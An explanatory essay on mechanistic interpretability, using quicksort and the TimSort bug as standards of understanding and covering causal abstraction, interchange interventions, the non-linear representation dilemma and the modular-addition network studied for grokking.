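# Recovering the algorithm inside a neural network, and how far it can be understood as quicksort is

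## What is known about quicksort, and what a trained network gives instead

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A developer chooses the function's general form and a training procedure, which adjusts the parameters slightly, example after example, until the outputs are good. The finished network may translate or write code, but it comes with no explanation of how it does so. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to provide one. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as the study of a network's inner computations with the aim of "translating them into human-understandable algorithms". An algorithm is a definite procedure that takes an input and finishes with an answer.

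Researchers disagree about how complete the translation has to be. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) sets the goal of fully understanding how networks work, while others in the field have turned to more modest goals that are more immediately useful. The classic algorithms of computer science are a natural standard for a complete translation, because people understand them about as well as they understand anything. Quicksort, a method for putting a list in order, is one of the best studied.

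### Running quicksort on six numbers

Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist, thought of quicksort in 1959 while working on machine translation from Russian, which required sorting words alphabetically. According to a history page from Stanford (2008), he could not program it in the only language he knew. In 1961 he took a class on Algol 60, a language in which a procedure can call itself, and found the program easy to write in it. *Algorithm 63, Partition; Algorithm 64, Quicksort; Algorithm 65, Find* (Hoare, 1961) presents quicksort and two companion procedures in two journal pages.

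*The Quicksort algorithm and related topics* (Iliopoulos, 2013) describes quicksort in three steps. The algorithm first chooses one element of the list, the pivot. It then compares every other element with the pivot and rearranges the list so that smaller elements come before the pivot and larger ones after. Finally, it does the same to each of these two parts, until every part has one element or none.

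To sort the list 31, 7, 19, 40, 12, 25, a quicksort program that always uses the first element as the pivot starts by comparing 31 with the other five. It moves the four smaller numbers to the front of those five, then swaps 31 with the last of the four, which gives 25, 7, 19, 12, 31, 40. The 31 is now in its final position, fifth. Only 40 is to its right, so that side needs no sorting. Repeating the procedure twice more sorts the left side.

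| Part being sorted | Pivot | Comparisons | Whole list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31, 7, 19, 40, 12, 25 | 31 | 5 | 25, 7, 19, 12, 31, 40 |
| 25, 7, 19, 12 | 25 | 3 | 12, 7, 19, 25, 31, 40 |
| 12, 7, 19 | 12 | 2 | 7, 12, 19, 25, 31, 40 |

Quicksort can sort six numbers with ten comparisons, and anyone can follow the procedure after one example. Many programmers know about this much, but computer scientists know a good deal more.

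### What the understanding consists of

Quicksort's task has an exact specification. *Quicksort Revisited*, by Certezeanu, Drossopoulou and colleagues, requires that the output be in ascending order and that it hold the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. Without the second requirement, which is easy to forget, a program that overwrote the whole list with zeros would count as a sorting program.

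They also know why the rearranging step works. While the program scans the list, the elements after the pivot form three stretches, in this order: those smaller than the pivot, those at least as large, and those not yet examined. This is an invariant, a statement that stays true after every pass of a loop. It holds at the start, when the first two stretches are empty. If the next element is at least as large as the pivot, the second stretch grows by one. If it is smaller, the program swaps it with the first element of the second stretch, and the first stretch grows by one. Once nothing is left to examine, the invariant guarantees that every element smaller than the pivot comes before the rest, which is the purpose of the step.

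Hoare's own partition step worked differently, scanning from both ends. But *Algorithm 64 (quicksort)*, Filliâtre's machine-checked version of Hoare's program, states almost the same condition for the result: a stretch of elements no larger than the pivot, a stretch equal to it, and a stretch no smaller. A proof about the whole program can start from that condition and ignore how the scan achieved it.

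The proof is by induction on the length of the list. A list with one element or none is already in order. Suppose quicksort is correct for every list shorter than n. When it partitions a list of length n, both sides are shorter than n because the pivot belongs to neither, so by assumption quicksort sorts each side correctly. By the clause about "same elements", sorting only rearranges each side, so everything on the left is still smaller than the pivot and nothing on the right is. The whole list is therefore in order.

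*Proof of a Recursive Program* (Foley and Hoare, 1971) gave a proof of this kind, done by hand, ten years after the program appeared. Certezeanu and colleagues produced one with Dafny, a tool that checks proofs about code. Dafny proved fourteen of their eighteen intermediate statements unaided. For the other four they supplied lemmas, only some of which they had proved in Dafny.

Then there is the cost. If the pivot is always the smallest or largest element left, each round removes only the pivot, and the total is (n−1) + (n−2) + … + 1, or n(n−1)/2 comparisons. For six numbers that makes 15. With pivots chosen at random the average is far lower, and a short argument that Iliopoulos reproduces gives it exactly. Number the elements by their final places. Quicksort compares the elements bound for places i and j only if one of the two is the first pivot to come from the stretch between i and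 j inclusive, since any other pivot from that stretch sends them to opposite sides for good. The stretch has j−i+1 elements, each equally likely to come first, so the probability is 2/(j−i+1). Neighbours in the final order always meet. The smallest and largest of a million elements meet with a probability of two in a million. Adding up over all pairs gives

average comparisons = 2(n+1)Hₙ − 4n, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

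Quicksort makes an average of 10.3 comparisons to sort six elements and about 24.8 million to sort a million. The worst case for a million elements is about 5 × 10¹¹ comparisons, some 20,000 times the average. Iliopoulos also derives the variance, which implies that the count for a million elements typically differs from the average by about 650,000, or less than 3%.

The inputs that make quicksort slow are also known. If the pivot is always the first element, a list that is already in order is the worst case, because every pivot is the smallest element left. Programmers avoid this by choosing the middle element, the median of a few, or a random one. McIlroy (1999), in *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort*, showed that none of these defences is complete. Library versions of quicksort usually call a separate function to compare two elements, and McIlroy wrote one that chooses the elements' values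 during the sort. Every element starts without a value. When the sort compares two elements without values, the function gives one of them, preferably the likely pivot, a value above all those fixed so far but below all those still undecided. Almost every other element then turns out to be larger than the pivot, so the partition step splits off very little.

This works even against random pivots, because the function assigns values only after the program has chosen each pivot. Random pivots do keep the expected number of comparisons low for any list fixed beforehand. OpenBSD's *antiqsort.c*, a test built on McIlroy's code, lists 8,388,649 comparisons for 4,096 elements with random pivots, while the formula gives an average of about 56,500.

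McIlroy also predicted the attack's effect from how each version chooses its pivot. When the pivot is the median of three elements, the larger side shrinks by two elements a round. A more careful library version examines more elements before choosing, so the larger side shrinks by six, and McIlroy reasoned that it should make fewer comparisons by a factor of nearly three. The measured counts were about 0.25n² and 0.088n², in line with the prediction.

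People who know a procedure this well can also change it. Certezeanu and colleagues rewrote recursive quicksort as a loop that keeps a list of the parts still to sort. They noticed that neighbouring parts always have a finished pivot between them, so the loop only needs to store the pivots' positions. Others built introsort, which switches to another method, heapsort, if partitions keep coming out lopsided. On McIlroy's 4,096 elements, introsort needs 151,580 comparisons.

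### The algorithm and the code

All of this is knowledge of quicksort on paper. People can understand an algorithm on paper and still be wrong about the program that a computer runs. The best-known case is another sorting algorithm, TimSort, which Tim Peters wrote for Python in 2002. Java and Android adopted it too, and de Gouw and de Boer put the number of devices that use it well into the billions.

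TimSort finds runs, which are stretches of the list already in order, and merges them. It keeps the lengths of the waiting runs in an array, and merges runs so that each one is longer than the next, and longer than the next two together. Under that rule, run lengths grow so fast that even a huge list cannot have many runs waiting, so the programmers made the array small.

In *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections*, de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017) tried to prove the Java version correct and could not, because the rule did not hold. Suppose the waiting runs have lengths 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30. Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, the program merges 25 with 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30. It then checks the last three lengths and stops, because 80 is greater than 45 + 30 and 45 is greater than 30. But 120 is less than 80 + 45, which breaks the rule, and the program does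 not check that far back. If this happens often enough, more runs are left waiting than the array has room for. The group built a list of 67,108,864 elements that needed 41 places when Java had reserved 40, and the sort crashed.

De Gouw and colleagues reported the bug in February 2015 and described it that summer in *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken* (2015). After an earlier bug report, Java's maintainers had enlarged the array for mid-sized lists without fixing the faulty check. They now enlarged the array again, while Python and Android fixed the check. De Gouw and colleagues objected that this left Java with an algorithm "not fully understood", and admitted that they could not find a correct invariant for it either. They produced a machine-checked proof for the repaired version, which took over two million inference steps according to de Gouw and de Boer. The proof shows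 that the program finishes without crashing, but they did not prove that the output is in order.

A sorting routine ran for over a decade on a vast number of machines. Its source code was open and its comments stated the intended invariant, but the invariant did not always hold. Testing had not revealed the error because the inputs that trigger it are rare and enormous. Anyone who hopes to understand a neural network starts with much less, because the network has no comments and never had any source code.

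### What a trained network consists of

Most networks are built from layers. A layer takes a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each, and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function. The usual textbook choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each weighted sum, together with its constant and function, is a neuron. The weights and constants are called parameters, and are fixed after training. The neurons' outputs for a given input are called activations.

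For example, a small network takes two non-negative numbers, a and b, and has two neurons. The first computes ReLU(a − b), with weights 1 and −1. The second computes ReLU(b), with weights 0 and 1. The output adds the two. For 31 and 7 the activations are 24 and 7, and for 7 and 31 they are 0 and 31, so the output is 31 both times. The network returns the larger number, which is the kind of comparison that sorting programs such as quicksort rely on. Someone given only the six weights, 1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and 1, would have to work out that the network does this.

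Networks that handle sequences need a way to combine items. A recurrent network reads one item at a time, together with its own previous activations, and uses the same weights at every step. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, processes the whole sequence in parallel. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its results. Ordinary layers work on each token separately, while attention layers carry information between tokens. For each token, an attention layer computes how much weight to give the tokens it can draw on, usually the earlier ones, and adds in a weighted mixture of information from them. At the end, the network converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities.

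Training needs a measure of error, called the training loss. For language models this is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. It is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 0.01 for 99%. The training procedure repeatedly changes each parameter slightly to lower the average loss. No one specifies what method the network should use to find the answer. Neel Nanda made this point in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about a small network that had learned to do arithmetic using trigonometry, when he remarked that the only instruction had been to "get good cross-entropy loss".

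Before Hoare wrote quicksort, he had a specification that covers every possible list. A network is instead trained to reduce a loss averaged over examples. A low loss means that the network did well on inputs like those it saw, but it doesn't establish what the network does on other inputs.

### Weights as a compiled program

Software engineers sometimes have to reverse engineer a program from its binary, the machine instructions a compiler produced, because they don't have the source code. In 2022, Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compared understanding a neural network to this task. The parameters correspond to the binary, the architecture (the arrangement of layers) to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the computer's memory. Olah uses the comparison to argue that understanding a network is possible. Nobody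 can learn what a large network does by going through its inputs, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their size. The same is true of ordinary programs, since a list of just twenty different elements has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. People can still understand quicksort because its code is a short description of what happens in every case. A network's parameters are also a finite description, though a very long one.

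To understand an instruction such as y = x + 5 in a program, a reader has to know what x and y stand for. Similarly, to understand a weight in a network, a reader has to know what the activations at both ends of it represent. Olah compares variables to features, which are properties of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as the presence of a curve or a car in a picture. A feature often corresponds to a direction, which is a particular pattern across many neurons, rather than to a single neuron. A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them that together perform a recognisable task. A team at OpenAI under Olah proposed these ideas about features and circuits in 2020, and also conjectured that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* describes all three claims as speculative.

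Olah concedes that a feature is less clearly defined than a variable. Defining a feature as any property that a person can put into words excludes whatever a network represents that people have no words for. Defining it as any function of the input makes "car or cat" as good a feature as "car", so the term no longer distinguishes features from anything else. Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which the activations break down, but admits that this is fuzzy.

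Compilers mostly store one thing in each byte of memory, which greatly helps reverse engineers. Networks sometimes similarly give a feature its own neuron, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For those neurons, the reader has to find the variables before reading the program.

The comparison with compiled code shows what the work involves, but it gives less reason for confidence that the work will succeed. Olah points out that operating systems are also enormous and that people do come to understand them. But programmers wrote the source code of those systems for other programmers to read, in parts with separate jobs, and the compiler kept much of that structure. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces anything as orderly.

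Five questions cover what computer scientists know about quicksort. We can ask the same questions in those experiments, and about any algorithm that someone reports having found in a network. The two-neuron network above is simple enough that we can answer all five for it.

1. What does it compute? The larger of two numbers, provided that b is not negative.
2. By which steps? It subtracts b from a, replaces a negative result with zero, and adds b back.
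3. Why is that correct? If a is larger, the sum is (a − b) + b, which is a. Otherwise it is 0 + b.
4. Where does it fail? When b is negative, the second neuron outputs zero and b is lost. For 5 and −3 the network returns 8. A test set of positive numbers would never bring this to light.
5. Could one rebuild it, or change it on purpose? A third neuron that computes ReLU(−b), subtracted from the output, restores the lost value: for 5 and −3 the network then returns 8 − 3, which is 5.

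## When a network counts as carrying out an algorithm

Anyone who asks which steps a network takes to reach its answer assumes that some descriptions of those steps are right and others wrong. For quicksort, a description can be checked against the source code. A trained network has no such code, so researchers need another criterion for deciding that its weights carry out one algorithm rather than another that gives the same answers.

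In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing anything that processes information: what it computes, what procedure it uses, and what hardware carries out the procedure. Quicksort and TimSort both produce a list in ascending order, but they use different procedures. Either procedure could be carried out by a laptop or by a person moving numbered cards around on a table.

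Comparing a system's inputs with its outputs shows what it computes but not how. Two sorting programs can return the same list for every input and use very different methods. Timing them might still tell them apart, since a list that is already in order is the worst case for some versions of quicksort and an easy one for TimSort. Timing usually doesn't help with a neural network, because the network does the same number of additions and multiplications whichever numbers it receives.

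In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out that in one sense we also know everything about a network at the hardware level, since we can read all its weights and record all its activations. We don't yet know the procedure in between. They set out to define when a proposed procedure is a faithful simplification of the network's arithmetic rather than just a plausible story about it.

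### Finding the smaller of two numbers

A network with ten weights is enough to show what such a definition has to do. It comes from ARC, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety. ARC's researchers trained a set of tiny networks on simple tasks, and while analysing one of them they found how to build a perfect version by hand. It takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, one after the other, and outputs the position of the smaller one, which is 0 or 1. (The trained version is wrong about once in 13,000 random pairs.)

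The network is recurrent and has two neurons, whose activations we can call p and q. Together they form the hidden state (p, q), which starts at (0, 0) and carries over from one number to the next. When a number x arrives, the network computes

new p = ReLU(−p + q + x)

new q = ReLU(p − q − x)

After reading both numbers, the network scores position 0 as p − q and position 1 as q − p, then answers with the higher-scoring position. The ten weights are the 1s and −1s in these four formulas. The table shows two ordinary runs and three in which someone overwrites a hidden state partway through.

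| Run | State after x₀ | State after x₁ | Scores for positions 0 and 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 | (3, 0) | (2, 0) | 2, −2 | 0 |
| 5, 3 | (5, 0) | (0, 2) | −2, 2 | 1 |
| 3, 5, with the final state from 5, 3 | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | −2, 2 | 1 |
| 3, 5, with the first state from 5, 3 | (5, 0) | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | tie |
| 3, 5, with the first state from a run that starts with 7 | (7, 0) | (0, 2) | −2, 2 | 1 |

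The network is correct for every pair of unequal numbers. The proof uses the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, which holds for any number z because one of the two terms is always zero. After the first number, p is ReLU(x₀) and q is ReLU(−x₀), so p − q = x₀. In the second step the neurons therefore compute ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). By the same identity, the score for position 0 is x₁ − x₀ and the score for position 1 is x₀ − x₁, so the position of the smaller number has the positive score.

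The proof is about the network's answers, which many different algorithms would give, so it doesn't show which algorithm the network carries out. The network looks like it follows three steps: remember the first number, check whether it is smaller than the second, and report position 0 if it is and position 1 if not.

### Two routes to the same result

We need a rule, called an abstraction map, that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The algorithm has two variables between input and output, the remembered number and the yes-or-no result of the comparison. The map computes the remembered number as p − q from the first hidden state. It sets the comparison result to "yes" if p is positive in the final hidden state and "no" if q is positive there.

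We can find the values of the algorithm's variables for an input in two ways. We can run the network and translate its activations, or run the algorithm on the same input. The basic requirement is that both methods give the same values. When the input is 3 and 5, the hidden states (3, 0) and (2, 0) translate into "3" and "yes", which are the values the algorithm has at those points.

However, agreement on ordinary runs is not enough to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm. A different algorithm could first find the smaller number, then return position 0 if that number equals x₀ and position 1 otherwise. The smaller number can be computed from the network's two hidden states, because the first gives x₀ and the final one gives the difference between x₁ and x₀. So some map also always translates the network's activations into this algorithm's variable, and the network and the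 algorithm always give the same answer.

We can see what is wrong with the rival algorithm by intervening on the network, which means overwriting some of its activations during a run. In an interchange intervention, the new values are the ones the same activations take on another input. Suppose we run the network on 3 and 5 but overwrite both hidden states with those from the run on 5 and 3. The smaller number is 3 in both runs, so under the rival algorithm this changes nothing and the answer should still be position 0, but the network answers position 1.

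The original algorithm passes the test. Putting the final state from the run on 5 and 3 into the run on 3 and 5 changes the comparison from "yes" to "no", and both the network and the algorithm then answer position 1. The opposite swap changes the other run's answer to position 0. Swapping the first states makes the network compare 5 with 5, or 3 with 3, which gives a tie, as it should if the first state is the remembered number. Every such swap works because, in the formulas, the second step uses the first state only through p − q, and the answer depends only on which of the final p and q is positive.

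Geiger and colleagues build their definition on this requirement. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if, for every intervention that the map can translate,

translation of (the network's run under the intervention) = the algorithm's run under the translated intervention.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone does not specify which activations represent each variable of the algorithm. The version that does, called constructive abstraction, assigns each variable its own group of activations, with no overlap between groups. The description leaves out activations that belong to no variable.

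Geiger and colleagues show that any such map combines three operations: ignoring some activations, merging others into one variable, and merging values whose differences don't matter. To study only the comparison in the hand-built network, we ignore the first hidden state, treat the final p and q as one variable, and reduce that variable's infinitely many values to "yes" and "no".

How much detail to leave out is a choice. The same paper applies these operations to bubble sort, which passes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. The full description has variables for every comparison and for every position in the list after every pass. Dropping the comparisons leaves a sequence of partly sorted lists. Merging the passes and keeping the last value in each position leaves only the unsorted list and the sorted one. All three descriptions of the process are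 correct, but the last is at Marr's level of what is computed.

Exact agreement is also a strict standard for a trained network. The usual measure of partial agreement is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. It is one measure of an explanation's faithfulness, which is how closely the explanation matches what the network computes.

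Trained networks often spread one variable over several neurons, which makes it hard to assign each variable its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a model that stores two values, each 0 or 1, in two neurons whose coordinates are rotated by 20 degrees. If only the first value is 1, the neurons hold 0.94 and −0.34. If only the second is 1, they hold 0.34 and 0.94. Overwriting either neuron disturbs both values, but rotating the coordinates back by 20 degrees separates the values, so a researcher can overwrite each one without changing the other.

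Geiger and others studied a network trained on a matching task. Given two pairs of objects, the network should answer "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. They could not map this algorithm onto the network by assigning its variables to whole neurons, but they could after rotating one layer's coordinates. They found the rotation by the same kind of gradual adjustment that trains networks.

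### Rocks, random networks and unrestricted maps

If a map may rotate the activations before translating them, there is no obvious reason to forbid more complicated rearrangements. Philosophers know this as a problem about what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) traces the problem to arguments published by Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992.

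Putnam's argument can be illustrated with a rock. An automaton is a simple machine with a fixed set of states, such as one that goes from red to green to amber and back to red. A rock lying in the sun also passes through a series of states, as its temperature and the positions of its atoms change. If we call the first of these states "red", the second "green", the third "amber", the fourth "red" again, and so on, the rock goes through the automaton's states in the right order. The same kind of relabeling works for any other automaton, so we would learn nothing about a brain or a computer from being told that it runs some program.

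David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that such a translation covers only the states that actually occurred. An automaton also has states it would have entered if something had been different, and the list of labels doesn't match these to anything in the rock. Chalmers therefore required the physical system to have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the automaton's state, with the same causal relations between them. Interventions test for these causal relations, so causal abstraction might seem to have answered Putnam.

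Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five conditions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The result holds when the maps between network and algorithm are unrestricted and the interventions use values that actual inputs can produce. Finding a causal abstraction with such maps therefore doesn't show which algorithm the network carries out.

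1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. Different inputs always lead to different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions matter most. If every input produces different activations in a layer, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from those activations and compute whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. If every output is reachable from that layer, the map can also turn an altered variable back into activations that produce the required answer. The network then contributes little more than a record of the input and a way to produce outputs.

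The hand-built network does not meet the second condition. Its final state is (2, 0) for both the pair 3 and 5 and the pair 13 and 15. No map, however complicated, can recover the smaller number from that state, because it would have to translate (2, 0) into 3 in one case and 13 in the other. Large networks tend to discard less information. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding error, a transformer with random weights almost surely produces different states for different inputs.

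Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. They tested Pythia, a family of open language models in several sizes, on a task called indirect object identification. In one example, two friends called Juana and Kristi find a mango, the text stops just as Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order both times or in reverse order the second time. They trained a separate reversible neural network to serve as the map.

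With an eight-layer map, interchange intervention accuracy for the largest model (410 million parameters) was near 100% before training began and at every stage afterwards. The model only started to get the task right after about 3,000 training steps. The algorithm could also be matched to the two smallest models, which never learned the task. A model with random weights has no procedure for working out who received the mango, so the map must have supplied the procedure.

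### What a restriction buys and costs

The natural remedy is to restrict the maps. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with linear maps, which can rotate a layer's coordinates but not bend them. These came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose with the model's performance on the task. A linear map is too simple to do much of the computing itself, so a good match is better evidence about the network than one found with an unrestricted map.

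The restriction also changes the conclusions. On the matching task with two pairs of objects, linear maps fit the obvious algorithm well in the early layers but much worse in the third, which suggests that the network no longer keeps the two checks separate by then. Non-linear maps fit nearly perfectly in all three layers, so whether the third layer counts as containing the variables depends on which maps one allows.

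This creates the dilemma in the paper's title. The definition of causal abstraction does not require networks to store variables linearly, and some do not. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which the direction of the activations gives the symbol and their order of magnitude gives its place in the sequence. A linear map would miss this. They knew of no variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly, but *Parasite Features* (2026) cites a growing number of results on internal representations too complex for a linear account, and recommends more expressive maps when simple ones fail.

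Using a linear map doesn't guarantee a sound match either. *Parasite Features* shows, in theory and in experiments, that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into something that behaves like the variable a researcher is looking for. On tasks that needed more than a rotation, pure rotations found nothing meaningful. A somewhat more flexible kind of map found more, including false pathways. In one grammar test, for example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

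Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps in the experiment with names, but admit that they cannot give a formal reason, and they advise deciding case by case. One of their results suggests also testing a map on inputs it was not trained on. When they trained a non-linear map on texts with one set of names and tried it on texts with other names, its accuracy was low. A map that has memorised how to produce the right answers for particular inputs should fail in this way, but a map that captures a variable the network uses should still work on new ones.

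Geiger, Harding and Icard centre their reply on generalisation. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network carries out every algorithm that some map can match to it, but they deny that every such algorithm explains the network's behaviour. Their example is a circuit for the matching task that checks the first pair, then computes and outputs the final answer directly from all four objects, without checking the second pair separately. The first check and the final answer together determine whether the second pair matches, so a reversible relabelling turns this circuit into the step-by-step algorithm. However, overwriting "the second pair matches" then means replacing one of the circuit's functions with another, not just changing a stored value.

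They think the step-by-step algorithm is justified as an explanation if it predicts what happens in new cases. Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces, and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If the child checks each pair for sameness and then compares the results, the child should also solve the task with arrows. If the child fails with arrows, the intermediate state did not represent sameness in general.

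This seems the better answer to the triviality objection, because it replaces a rule about the form of the map with a test that a bad map can fail. The drawback is that the result depends on which new inputs someone thinks to try, whereas the original definition allowed a yes-or-no answer about a network and an algorithm. The TimSort bug shows how long a failure can stay hidden when the inputs that cause it are rare.

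### Many algorithms for one network

Even if the maps are restricted, several algorithms may pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this in networks small enough to search the candidates systematically. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. They followed the two strategies that researchers use on larger networks.

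The first strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every subset of the network's neurons and connections as a separate network, and 85 of these circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with the neurons that feed into it. They found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

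The second strategy is to start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried two of the 56 ways to build XOR from AND, OR and negation within three levels of gates. For each, they searched for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values, then tested each match with interchange interventions. Both algorithms had placements that passed perfectly, 159 in total.

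Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of one algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. A network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had the same problem. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that each did those layers' part of the task.

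These numbers somewhat overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm on different neurons, and a network with spare neurons can hold one intermediate result in several places. When they trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, which leaves less spare capacity, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so a test on it rules out less than one on a richer task. Still, two different algorithms passed the kind of test that eliminated the rival in the two-number example.

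Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria. Unlike the accuracy measure used in practice, causal abstraction in its full form requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify anything it leaves out.

They also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could accept any explanation that lets them do so. It is harder to understand a network as well as we understand quicksort this way, because explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree about an untried change, and people who repair or improve a program make such changes.

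### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

If one network can have many valid descriptions, it may be easier to ask whether two networks have the same ones. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call this relation interpretive equivalence. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This lets researchers compare two networks without writing down an algorithm for either.

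Their procedure first makes variants of each network by altering components that have no effect on the behaviour in question, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. It then measures how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's, to check whether a network is closer to its own variant or to the other network. If the two networks share an interpretation, the variant should be closer only about half the time, giving a score, called congruity, near 1. If the variant is always closer, congruity is 0.

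Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 transformer variants of each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and check the result, and two look for duplicates by counting. Pairs of networks that shared an algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and pairs of a sorting and a counting network scored 0.01. All 600 networks solved the task with at least 96% accuracy, so their answers alone would hardly have distinguished them.

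Sun and Toneva also compared Pythia models with versions of GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI, on the task of working out who received something. Other researchers had already reported that the two families use different circuits for this task. The average congruity was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between the two. Sun and Toneva could not fully explain why two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to versions of GPT-2.

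The earlier difficulties also apply to this method. It compares activations through linear translations, so it could miss a similarity that only a non-linear translation would reveal. Using it also requires knowing beforehand which components are irrelevant to the behaviour. Sun and Toneva prove that similar activations imply similar interpretations only when the interpretations are detailed enough. A very coarse interpretation fits so many different networks that comparing their activations is a poor way to judge whether they share it.

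The method can save work. Pythia's versions with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters came out as equivalent on this task, so researchers still have to interpret the small one, but their interpretation should also hold for the large one.

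## Recovering an algorithm from weights: addition modulo a prime

In most of the examples so far, someone wrote down an algorithm first and then looked for it in a network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) instead trained a small transformer to do arithmetic and worked out its algorithm from the weights. Neel Nanda's talk was about this network, which researchers still use as a standard test case.

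The task is addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, which becomes 17. Hours on a clock work the same way, with 12 in place of 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830.

The network receives three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and scores each of the 113 possible answers. The numbers are given as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicates that 51 comes after 50. An embedding table assigns 128 values to each symbol. These values start out random, and training adjusts them along with the other parameters, about 227,000 in all. The embeddings then pass through one attention layer with four heads, which are attention calculations that run in parallel, and one layer of 512 ReLU neurons.

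Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%, while accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the data, accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking. Memorising the 3,830 training answers would not explain high accuracy on the other pairs, so by then the weights had to contain a more general method.

### Waves in the embedding table

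The first clue was in the embedding table. In each of its 128 columns, the entries for 0 through 112 form a list of 113 numbers, and a Fourier transform rewrites any such list as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency k, the number of full cycles it makes over the length of the list, and there are 56 different frequencies.

A random table would contain all 56 frequencies in similar amounts. The trained table contained only six to any noticeable degree, and the rest of the network made significant use of five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies. Later in the network, the attention weights in one head rose and fell with frequency 35 as the inputs changed, and the activation of one neuron did so with frequency 42.

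For each key frequency k, the table gives a number a the values cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. With k = 1, the numbers 0 to 112 would appear around the circle in order. With k = 14, each number is 14 places further round than the one before. A circle suits modular addition because both return to 0 after 112.

### From two angles to their sum

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network adds numbers by adding angles. It doesn't have the angles themselves, only their cosines and sines, but two identities from school trigonometry get around this. If w stands for 2πk/113, then

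cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

To score a possible answer c, the network uses a third identity:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) don't depend on the inputs, so they can be constants in the output weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

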